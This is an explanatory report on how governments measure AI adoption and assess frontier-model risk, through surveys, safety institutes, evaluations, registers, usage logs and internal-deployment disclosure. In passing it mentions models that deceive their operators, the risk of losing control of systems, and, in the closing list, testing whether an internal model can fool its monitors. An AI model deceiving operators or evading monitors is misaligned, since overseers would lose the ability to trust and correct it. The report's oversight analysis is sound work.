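# How governments measure AI use and assess AI risks, and what their evidence can show

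## What governments want to know about AI, and who can tell them

Governments collect evidence about AI, as they do about prices, traffic and disease, because officials would otherwise have to base decisions on anecdotes and what companies tell them. The evidence comes from surveys of firms and workers, public registers, documents that companies publish, tests of AI models, incident reports and audits. Many of the institutions and legal powers involved are new. Britain set up the first state body for testing advanced AI in November 2023, and the European Union has been able to fine the companies behind general-purpose models only since August 2026.

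An AI model is a program that a company makes by running a learning procedure on a very large body of text, images or other data. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Lawmakers identify frontier models by the computing power used in training, the company's revenue or tested capability. A *developer* is a company that trains models, as distinct from the firms and people who use them.

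Officials want to know who uses AI, how much they use it, and what they use it for. They also want to know how dangerous the most capable models are and whether developers do what they say they do.

It helps to separate these questions because different people can answer them. A labour ministry that wants to know whether accountants use chatbots can ask accountants. A survey can't show whether a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Testing that requires the model, which the developer has, and a good understanding of what makes such weapons hard to build, some of which is secret and held by governments. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British testing body, says that only governments can run tests that touch on national security, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. At first, only people inside a company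 know whether it ran the tests it promised. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, therefore calls for legal protection for whistleblowers as well as mandatory reporting.

### Five ways of finding out

Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon. Officials can find out more in several ways, and people often use the terms for these methods loosely.

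*Measurement* is the broadest term. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) use it to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and use *monitoring* to mean measurement that continues over time, so that changes show up. To check the weapon claim, an official might count how many people use the model, how many ask it about dangerous pathogens, and how often it refuses. These numbers are useful, but they don't settle the claim, because a model that has refused a thousand requests might still answer the next one.

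*Disclosure* means that the developer tells the public or an authority what it knows, by choice or because a law requires it. Here it might publish a description of its weapons test, the result, and the threshold above which it would have held the model back. Officials can then hold the company to what it has said. But they still know only what the company has told them about the model, and a company can honestly disclose a poorly designed test.

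An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers could ask the model virology questions or try to persuade it to answer requests it normally refuses. At greater expense, they could give one group of novices the model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets with a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one. Anyone with access to the model, including its developer, can run an evaluation. In 2023, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies. The UK government wrote at the time that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results.

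In an *audit*, an outsider examines whether a developer's claims or practices meet a stated standard. Many developers publish a safety framework, which states the risks they test for, the thresholds they set and what they will do when a model reaches one. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that before every release it will switch off the model's safeguards and test whether the model can help someone make weapons. The auditor asks for the records and checks that staff ran the test. The developer can pass the audit even if the model is dangerous, because the framework may require the wrong test.

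*Verification* means using evidence the developer does not control to establish that the claim is true. A government institute might write its own questions, keep them from the company, run them on the model, and check that the model it tested is the one customers get. Even then, it is hard to verify that a model "cannot" help a novice, because a single success would refute the claim, however many novices had failed before. If testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval, which statisticians' "rule of three" estimates by dividing three by the number of attempts). That estimate applies to real attackers only if they try the same sorts of things as the testers, which they may not. According to the British founding paper, evaluations may not find the limits of a model's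 capabilities or give assurance that safeguards work. An institute can realistically verify only how much help a particular model gave particular testers after a given amount of effort.

### Why no single test measures risk

If the institute finds that the developer was wrong, and that the model does give a novice real help when testers try hard to get it, the next question is how worried a minister should be.

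The finding is about *capability*, which is what a model can do when testers get its best performance out of it. The effort they put into prompts, tools and computing budget to get that performance is called *elicitation*, and weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. *Safeguards*, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its inputs and outputs, limit how much of that capability an ordinary user can reach. The model's behavior when nobody is asking for harm also matters, because a model that deceives its operators is a problem even if every user is benign. This behavior matters more as companies let models act on their own in computer systems.

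Who has access to a model also matters. A developer may limit it to a few vetted laboratories, sell it to anyone with a subscription, or publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Publishing the weights is hard to reverse, and users who have them can often remove the safeguards. A restriction by one company also doesn't hold for long. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as frontier closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The finding may not carry over to biology, but it suggests that a government may have little time between learning that one company's model is dangerous and seeing a similar one become freely available.

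Some of the risk also depends on protections outside the model, such as whether companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers and whether hospitals would notice an outbreak early. For deliberate misuse, the model's capability, people's access to it and these outside protections combine more like factors being multiplied than added. A very capable model that no ill-intentioned person can reach adds little risk, while a mediocre one in millions of hands might add a good deal. An 80 percent score on a virology test therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of danger.

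The UK government split its early test priorities along similar lines, into capabilities that could aid misuse, effects on society such as manipulation and bias, the strength of safeguards and security, and the abilities and tendencies that might lead to people losing control of a system. Its paper also states that the institute would not declare any system "safe". That seems right, and not just cautious, because so much of the risk depends on things other than the system.

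### Coverage, independence and validity

How far an official can rely on a piece of evidence depends on what it leaves out (its *coverage*), who controls it (its *independence*), and whether it measures what people think it measures (its *validity*).

Gaps in coverage are the easiest to overlook, because the results don't show what is missing. When testing depends on voluntary agreements, testers see the models of developers who agreed, and they may never see a model that a company uses only internally.

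A study can be more or less independent, depending on who chose the questions, who paid, who supplied the model, and who could have stopped publication. An institute may write its own test and still rely on the developer for access to the model.

Much of the technical argument is about validity. A model can do very well on written questions about viruses but be of little use to someone working in a laboratory, or the reverse. *The Closing Window* says that work to spell out how AI could cause catastrophe is still at a very early stage, and warns that benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) often miss important capabilities. Validity also depends on what was tested, because customers rarely use a model without the instructions, tools and filters that a product adds to it. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises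 a piece by the Singapore AI Safety Institute on how to test whole systems in conditions that mirror real use.

These three can conflict. A developer's own test may well be the most valid, since its staff know the model and have full access to it, but such a test is also the least independent. Publishing a test in full lets outsiders check it, but the questions may then end up in the next model's training data or help an attacker. In another of the pieces that AISI summarises, Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, while withholding sensitive chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber material and details of how testers broke through safeguards. That is a sensible compromise, though the public then has to trust the institute about the tests where the stakes are highest.

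To judge how good the evidence needs to be, France's institute suggests starting from the decision, by establishing who will use the result, for what, and which findings would change the next step. A rough survey may be good enough for setting a training budget, but nobody should rely on an equally rough test to decide whether a model is fit for release.

### The 2021 proposal

The idea that governments should do this work themselves predates ChatGPT. In 2021, Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, of the developer Anthropic, argued that technical progress kept catching governments by surprise. Their examples were the spread of facial recognition, deepfakes, biased computer vision and language systems, and recommendation algorithms that radicalise people. They considered officials' usual response, convening some experts, too ad hoc and too slow. The field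 was already producing much of the information governments needed, in published papers, benchmark scores and records of the computing power used for each result.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to track both the AI systems already in use and the new capabilities emerging from research. Their main example of a system in use is facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems performed inconsistently for people of different genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. The following year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred systems and found significant demographic disparities. These were occasional audits, and Whittlestone and Clark proposed continuous testing, which would also catch systems that change after an update. For new capabilities, they suggested tracking publications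 and benchmarks, along with inputs such as data, funding and computing power. They reasoned that a language model's potential for benefit and harm grows with the computing power that goes into it, so monitoring who uses a lot of computing power could give early warning of who is about to have a powerful model.

The paper argued that the state should do this work itself rather than leave it to universities, partly so that the results fit the decisions policymakers face. The work would also train a group of officials who understand the technology and make government less dependent on third parties. Outside bodies could do some of it under contract, as long as government set the aims and kept the core data. The paper warned that a government might fund a measurement body that never connects with the people who make policy, and it recommended small pilot projects, each with an identified user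 inside government.

The paper predicts that if governments did nothing, companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to deploy harmful systems, the information gap would widen until surprised lawmakers wrote hurried, imprecise laws, and private interests would fund measurement schemes that suited them. The predictions have no dates or thresholds, so it is hard to say exactly what would count against them. The prediction of surprise, at least, has held up. In her foreword to the 2023 founding paper, the British technology secretary called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment" and admitted to surprise at the speed of progress.

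The proposal now looks modest in one respect. Officials would examine what any customer could buy, without seeking privileged access to companies' internal information. That works for facial recognition, but it would not let them examine a frontier model before its release. In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* took up the comparison with other sectors that governments monitor closely, and gave a chapter to why large general-purpose models are particularly difficult to monitor. *The Closing Window* goes much further and calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stockpiles of hardware. It argues that without such reporting, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

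### The bodies founded since 2023

Britain acted first, when the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced the institute on 2 November 2023, during an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute made the existing Frontier AI Taskforce permanent. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It tests models, does research and passes information between companies, governments and the public, but it is not a regulator and does not decide whether models are released. It had two dozen researchers according to an early statement of its approach, and now has more than 100 technical staff. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused it more on weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

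The U.S. Department of Commerce announced an American counterpart the same week, in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023). The US AI Safety Institute, within NIST, was to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide places where researchers could study emerging risks. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and made the centre industry's main point of contact in government. It was to sign voluntary agreements with developers, run unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and assess foreign systems. By November 2026 it had been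 renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page lists almost exactly the same tasks as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The EU AI Office differs from other bodies in that it enforces a law. The European Commission created it within its own administration through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office*, in force from 21 February 2024. Its tasks include developing ways to evaluate general-purpose models, watching for unforeseen risks and investigating possible infringements of the EU's AI Act. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), only the office can enforce the act's rules on such models. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that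 since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the office, can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In November 2024, nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States) and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the U.S. Department of Commerce described as a way to advance AI safety at a technical level. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network tries to make evaluations comparable across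 countries. Its first guidance, completed in 2026, advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, eliciting a model's best performance and keeping logs.

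## Surveys of firms and workers

The simplest way for a government to find out who uses AI is to ask people. Three surveys of the US economy, taken at nearly the same time, counted different things and produced different figures. In late 2025, 18 percent of businesses told the US Census Bureau that they used AI. In a survey by a group of economists, 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI (the kind that writes text or makes images) in their jobs. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed executives and estimated that firms employing 78 percent of the workforce used AI.

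### How the Census Bureau counts

The main American source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Each year the Census Bureau draws about 1.2 million businesses from its register, generally taking the same percentage from each industry in each state. It divides them into six panels of about 200,000 and contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business is contacted every twelve weeks. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the survey leaves out farms, railways, religious organisations, government and businesses with no employees.

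From September 2023, the bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. It gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. It also asked whether they expected to use AI in the next six months.

Taking part is voluntary, and most businesses don't reply. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts the response rate at around 10 percent for a longer set of AI questions that the bureau added from November 2025 to February 2026. About 117,000 businesses still replied, a very large sample compared with those of the other surveys.

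To correct for missing replies, the bureau gives more weight to the kinds of businesses that answered less often. If it writes to 200 small firms in Ohio and 20 reply, each reply counts for ten firms. It makes a similar adjustment by industry and size. These adjustments can't correct for a difference in response rates between AI users and otherwise similar non-users. Suppose 20 percent of firms use AI, and 12 percent of users reply but only 9.5 percent of non-users do. The overall response rate is then 10 percent, and the survey's estimate of AI use is 24 percent. The bureau doesn't directly measure errors like this one, and its published standard errors reflect only the chance involved in drawing a sample.

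Some respondents don't know the answer. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note comparing the three surveys, puts the "do not know" share at 10 to 11 percent in late 2025. The bureau keeps these replies in the total when it calculates percentages. If it dropped them, the 18 percent would become about 20.

### What happened when the question changed

On the original question, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 and 10 percent in September 2025. The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, reported the last two figures. A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no, because it did not use AI to make its bread.

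In November 2025 the bureau replaced "producing goods or services" in its question with "any of its business functions", and the reported rate of AI use jumped about seven points, to 17.3 percent. A government shutdown had stopped the survey for the six weeks before the change, so the two series don't overlap, and some of the jump could be real growth. But the old series had risen by only 3.9 percentage points in the year to September, or about half a point every seven weeks, so nearly all of the jump must have come from the wording.

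The effect varied by industry. Allen calculates that reported use rose by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing. Presumably a consultant who uses AI for research is already using it to produce the service, while a factory is more likely to use it in the office than on the production line.

Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used the last results from the old question to argue that demand for AI looked "surprisingly flimsy", with use falling sharply at the largest companies. It also cited a survey by Jon Hartley of Stanford and colleagues in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46 to 37 percent between June and September 2025. But the slowdown didn't last. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the bureau's results over six surveys at a time and found that use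 among firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30 percent early in 2026 to 40.7 percent by October.

Use across all firms rose too. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's running table of the bureau's results, gives 21.8 percent for the two weeks ending 26 July 2026 and 24.6 percent for those ending 4 October. (The bureau's own summaries sometimes date the same results two weeks later, by when it collected the answers.)

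Willison found that the bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026 because of an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The first two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent. Each panel answers every twelve weeks, so the fairest comparison is with the same panels' previous answers, which were 21.8 and 22.4 percent. The comparison shows steady growth and no obvious break. But it is too early to say the new name made no difference, because the bureau also changed its examples, which now include marketing, coding and pricing. The new examples might prompt more people to say yes while the unfamiliar name puts others off.

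### Counting firms or counting workers

Suppose an economy has 100 firms. Ninety of them have 5 workers each, and 9 of these use AI. The other ten have 500 workers each, and 6 of these use AI. Then 15 percent of firms use AI, but they employ 3,045 of the economy's 5,450 workers, or 56 percent. Statisticians call the 56 percent figure *employment-weighted*.

The share of workers who use AI differs from both figures. If a third of the staff at each of those 15 firms use it, and nobody does elsewhere, the share is about 19 percent. The Mint article wrongly reported an employment-weighted figure of 11 percent, calculated from firms' answers, as the share of Americans using AI at work.

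In the United States, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of firms but account for 27 percent of jobs, while the 0.9 percent of firms with 250 or more employees account for 56 percent. Weighting by employment therefore raises the Census figure for AI use. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and these firms employed 32 percent of workers.

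The main American results for late 2025 look like this:

| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Someone at the business | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Generative AI for one's job | 41% of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Any of seven types of AI technology | Firms employing 78% of workers |
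| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Text generation with large language models | Firms employing 54% of workers |

Allen thinks sampling and weighting probably explain most of the gap between the Census figure and the others. The Census Bureau's employment-weighted figure, published after his note, suggests otherwise for the executive survey. Weighting raises the Census figure from 18 to 32 percent, still 46 points below the executive survey's 78 percent. The executive survey's unweighted figure is also high, at 69 percent of the firms in its sample. That sample has too many large firms, but 38 percent of its respondents come from firms with fewer than 50 employees, so firm size alone is unlikely to explain the result.

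Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how people understand the question. The executives see a list that includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning. The list may prompt someone to count a sales-forecasting program that they wouldn't otherwise have thought of as AI. Executives may also know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, or feel some pressure to report that they use AI. The survey had only 1,032 responses, and executives interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer. Nobody has yet worked out how much each of these explanations contributes to the gap.

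The reference period matters less. In the survey of workers, 41 percent said they used generative AI for their job and 35 percent had done so in the previous week, so a two-week limit like the Census Bureau's would probably lower the figure by no more than about six points.

### Europe and Britain

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a survey of firms with at least 10 employees in 32 countries. The survey lists eight technologies, such as speech and image recognition, and asks whether the firm uses any of them for any purpose. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) compares this survey with the American one. About 4 percent of EU firms used AI in production. On average across European countries, five times as many firms used it for any purpose, which implies an overall rate of roughly 20 percent.

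The comparison was meant to explain why surveys of workers found more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms found the reverse. The St. Louis Fed analysis, some of whose authors also run the American worker survey, argued that the narrow Census question caused the discrepancy. In early 2025, about 7 percent of US firms used AI in production, a higher share than in all but two European countries. If the ratio between production and other uses had been the same as in Europe, 34 percent of US firms would have been using AI for some purpose.

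The economists could test the prediction against the new Census question, which produced a figure of 17 percent, half of what was predicted. Leaving out firms with fewer than 10 employees, as Eurostat does, made little difference. The economists suggest that Eurostat's list of technologies reminds people of uses that a general question misses, and the Census Bureau's longer questionnaires, which contain similar lists, did find higher rates. This seems plausible, but it means that the two official surveys cannot yet show whether American or European firms are ahead in AI use.

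Comparisons between countries are safer when they use a survey that asks the same questions in each one. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports such a survey of executives in four countries, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, which found that roughly 70 percent of firms used AI. *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), from the Japanese trade site @IT, lists the results by country: 78 percent in the United States, 71 in Britain, 65 in Germany and 59 in Australia. These levels are probably high for the same reasons as in the American executive survey, which is part of the same project. The ranking is more believable, provided that executives in each country were about equally inclined to reply and to say yes.

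### Where the surveys agree

The surveys show largely the same industries using AI most, though they differ on how much. In the Census results for late 2025, 37 percent of information firms used AI, the highest share of any industry, compared with 33 percent in professional services, 30 percent in finance, and 8 percent in accommodation and food services. Workers reported far more use in all four industries, but the gap was similar, with 70 percent in information, 63 percent in finance and 62 percent in professional services, against 21 percent in accommodation and food services. An official deciding where to offer training could therefore use either survey.

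The Census survey also measures change well, as long as the question stays the same. Firms' expectations have been fairly accurate. In the winter of 2025–26, their answers implied that 22 percent would be using AI within six months, and 21.8 percent were by late July.

Surveys that don't draw a representative sample are much less useful for estimating how many firms use AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had been through the bank's training programme for small-business owners, 86 percent of whom used AI. In the Census results, the rate for firms with fewer than 50 employees was between 21 and 24 percent, depending on size. People who apply to such a programme are probably keener than most to try new tools. The article says that the results reflect only the surveyed businesses, but its headline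 applies them to US small businesses in general.

Records of payments have a similar problem. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, about twice the Census figure. The data appear to come from Ramp, a financial technology company whose customers may not be representative of American businesses.

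### What a "yes" leaves out

A firm that has handed its customer service to AI and a firm where one person drafts letters with it both answer yes when asked whether they use AI. In the Census Bureau's longer questionnaire, 57 percent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Workers' answers also suggest that most use is light. In the late-2025 survey, 12 percent of workers had used generative AI every day of the previous week, and a Gallup survey in mid-2025 found that 8 percent of workers used AI daily. People are not very good at estimating how much they use a tool, so AI companies' records can be a better measure of how heavily people use AI.

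Employers also don't know about all of their staff's AI use. According to the Census data, workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, and these firms employed 41 percent of workers. Yet in the survey of workers, 35 percent of the whole workforce had used generative AI in the past week. Both figures could be right only if about 86 percent of the staff at those firms had used it that week and nobody at any other firm had, which is hard to believe. The two surveys cover slightly different groups of people, and workers who like AI may be more willing to answer questions about it, but the most likely explanation is that many businesses have AI users whom the person filling in the form doesn't know about. An Ipsos poll reported in MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* is consistent with this: 19 percent of small-business workers said that employees trying tools on their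 own had mostly driven adoption, while 11 percent credited the organisation.

People can also use AI without noticing, because software companies build it into products their customers already have. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 54 percent of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey used features inside programs such as accounting software. Those owners knew they were using AI, but a shopkeeper whose accounting program has started to sort receipts with machine learning might not know, and so might answer no when asked about using AI.

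The use of agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, is even harder to measure. In the same survey, 18 percent of AI users had them. A firm can report that it uses an agent, but its answer is the same whether the agent handles one order overnight or ten thousand. A survey of workers may miss this activity entirely, because no worker operates the agent while it runs.

Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) describes a proposal to ask AI-using firms for more detail in every survey, with questions about generative AI and its effects on the number of employees and on new employees. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* suggests adding questions to the main official household survey, including why some people don't use generative AI. The think tank acknowledges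 that this survey couldn't reliably show on its own whether AI had caused a change in employment. Firms' answers also can't reliably show cause and effect. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more functions tended to perform better commercially, but this may be because successful firms have more money to spend on AI.

The proposed additions cover AI use and jobs, and would not measure how often AI gives customers bad advice, leaks their data or helps someone commit fraud. A business may not know when these things happen, and one that does has little reason to report them in a voluntary survey about business conditions.

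## Registers, usage logs and developers' own use of AI

Records kept in the course of work avoid a weakness of surveys, which depend on people knowing and remembering how their organisation uses AI. Government agencies list the AI systems they run, and developers keep logs of what customers ask their models and what the models do inside the company. But the agency or developer that keeps a record also decides what goes into it and usually who can see it.

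### Registers of government AI

US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which runs the exercise, counts "use cases", meaning particular situations in which an agency uses AI for its work. A chatbot with 50,000 users can therefore be a single entry.

Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency describes each system's intended purpose, output and expected benefits. It also gives the stage of development, the supplier, the data behind the model and whether the system involves personal information. For a system in full use that it considers "high-impact", a label that brings minimum risk-management duties, the agency must also answer questions about testing, independent review, monitoring and appeals. Most of these questions are multiple choice. The agency reports whether it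 tested the system, but the form has no fields for the test results, the number of people affected, the cost or the error rate.

The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 entries a year earlier, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). About half, 1,818, were in use or on trial. The others were in development or had been retired, since agencies must list a retired system for one more year.

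It is unclear how much of the increase is new use. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings, a think tank, told FedScoop that the growth probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and also from NASA. NASA reported 425 uses, a rise of roughly 2,260 percent by FedScoop's calculation, which implies that it reported about 18 the year before. Without NASA, the total would have grown by 83 percent instead of 105. Brookings also counted more agencies submitting use cases, up from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025. The official figure of 56 may include agencies that reported only routine uses.

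The inventory also has large gaps by design. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't submit inventories, and other agencies leave out national security systems and most research. Agencies can report 20 routine uses collectively, including drafting documents, writing code and summarising meetings. A department's inventory might look the same whether a hundred staff or its entire workforce used a chatbot to draft letters. Agencies may also withhold entries from the public version where the law allows, but OMB forbids doing so to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

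Agencies have not always completed their AI inventories properly. In a 2023 audit, GAO, the US Congress's auditor, examined the inventories of 23 civilian agencies and told 15 of them to add required information and bring their data into line with the guidance. FedScoop found that agencies still differ widely in how many of their uses they label high-impact. Some of that variation must reflect differences in their work, but the label also determines who has to answer the safety questions, so an agency that applies it sparingly has fewer of them to answer.

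Britain has chosen to publish fewer, longer entries. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template with a short public summary and a more technical part. The technical part covers who is responsible for a tool, how it affects decisions, what data it uses and what could go wrong. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024. It applies to tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them, so it excludes most office software, and departments can withhold details for reasons such as national security. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that departments had published only 33 records by that January, and criticised the slow progress. Departments have published more since, but citizens still can't tell from a missing record whether a department has no such tool or hasn't described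 it yet.

The European Union's register will cover private suppliers as well as government. The AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses benefit claims, to enter them in an EU database with their purpose, a description of the data they use and the countries where they are on sale. Public authorities must register their own use of these systems and summarise its likely effects on people's rights. Private companies that only use a system don't have to register. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them, until December 2027 for most systems. There is therefore no meaningful count of registered systems yet.

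OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* found that 35 of 36 member countries used AI in at least one area of government, but only 11 had a formal standard for algorithmic transparency and 6 had an open register of algorithms. Only 10 measured the impact of any of their AI uses, financial or otherwise, although half said that evidence of potential savings informed their decisions to adopt AI. Officials apparently consider potential savings more often than they measure actual savings. The survey covered 2023 and 2024, so some countries may have introduced these measures since, and it had no data for Germany or the United States.

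### What conversation logs show

Developers have far more detailed records of AI use than any government. Anthropic has published several editions of its Economic Index, a study of what people use its Claude models for. The company samples conversations, removes identifying information, has Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each one, and publishes the totals. The questions in the January edition (Anthropic, 2026) included whether the conversation was for work, study or personal purposes, how much autonomy Claude had, how complex the task was and whether Claude succeeded at it.

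The samples are very large by survey standards. That edition drew on 2 million conversations, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). But the earlier samples covered short periods. The March edition used conversations from 5 to 12 February.

In June Anthropic switched to sampling conversations every day, and the results show why a sample from a single week can mislead. Personal use rose from around 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

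The June edition also examined what conversations produced, most often explanations (17 percent), documents and reports (15 percent) and guidance (11 percent). Code and other technical work together made up about a sixth. How much people delegated depended heavily on the product. In the ordinary chat product and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which is built for programmers, it took a single human prompt. A survey that asked only whether people used AI to write would have missed this difference.

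Using Claude to sort the conversations makes this analysis affordable, but its classifications are often guesses. A request to translate a letter looks much the same whether the letter is to a client or a relative, and Claude classified 42 percent of translations as work and 44 percent as personal. Claude also matches each task to the occupation that usually performs it, so a bakery owner who asks for help with an advertising campaign may be counted as a marketing manager. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't conclusively identify users' jobs, so its figures are better evidence about tasks than about occupations.

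OpenAI's main study of its users, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), used a similar method. Automated classifiers sorted messages from about 1.1 million conversations without the researchers reading them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent in June 2025, and only about 4 percent concerned programming. The study left out business accounts, so it probably understates work use. It is also older than the latest Claude figures and counts messages rather than conversations, but the gap in programming is too large for these differences to explain fully, and it also reflects the two companies' different customers.

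This is why neither study can represent the whole economy. When Anthropic surveyed a sample of Claude users, roughly 30 percent of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which account for 4 percent of US jobs. Few respondents were drivers, cooks or builders. The logs don't cover people who use a rival product or no AI, and Anthropic's figures for businesses that build Claude into their own software cover only traffic that comes directly to the company. If half of a country's accountants switched from Claude to ChatGPT, Anthropic's data would show a fall in accounting work even if accountants used AI as much as before. The logs also end with the conversation, so they can't show whether anyone sent a letter that Claude helped write, or whether using Claude saved any time.

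A statistical office could fix part of this by requiring every large developer to submit the same counts, using common definitions of a conversation, a work task and an occupation. That would go well beyond Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal, which did not involve privileged access to companies' data.

The obvious objection is privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and many would not want the state to have the transcripts. Developers could also fairly object that figures by industry and country would show rivals where a developer's business is growing.

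Neither objection rules out collecting totals. Statistical offices already handle confidential returns from businesses and avoid publishing figures that would identify a single firm. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper on a different kind of company data, suggests sharing the most sensitive measures only with governments or outside auditors, and this could also work for usage totals. Totals alone can't show whether a developer's classifier sorts conversations correctly. To check that, someone outside the company would have to read and label a sample of real conversations, perhaps from users who had agreed to it, and compare those labels with the classifier's.

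### Models at work inside their developers

Developers are also heavy users of AI, and outsiders know less about this use than any other. The Census Bureau's survey counts a developer with thousands of AI agents writing its code as one more firm that uses AI. Developers also use some models they have not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes three such models that Anthropic trained between the summer and October of 2026 and was using internally.

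Developers' own use of AI matters to officials because AI that speeds up AI research could bring dangerous capabilities sooner than anyone has planned for. The experts at a workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI* disagreed about how likely that is, and some saw AI-assisted research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The workshop still concluded that increasing automation was a potential source of major strategic surprise and warranted preparation now.

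California, New York and the EU already require some reporting on risks from internal use. But Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither the Californian law nor the EU's code of practice specifies what information about internal deployments developers should disclose. They propose a list, which covers any model that does "privileged" work such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use the same model. Among other things, a developer would state:

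- how the model relates to the company's public models, and how it scores on a few tests relevant to automating AI research
- which tasks it does, whether it typically runs for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- how the company monitors the model, and whether it has tested if the model can fool the monitors
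- which uses it forbids, and roughly how many employees have access.

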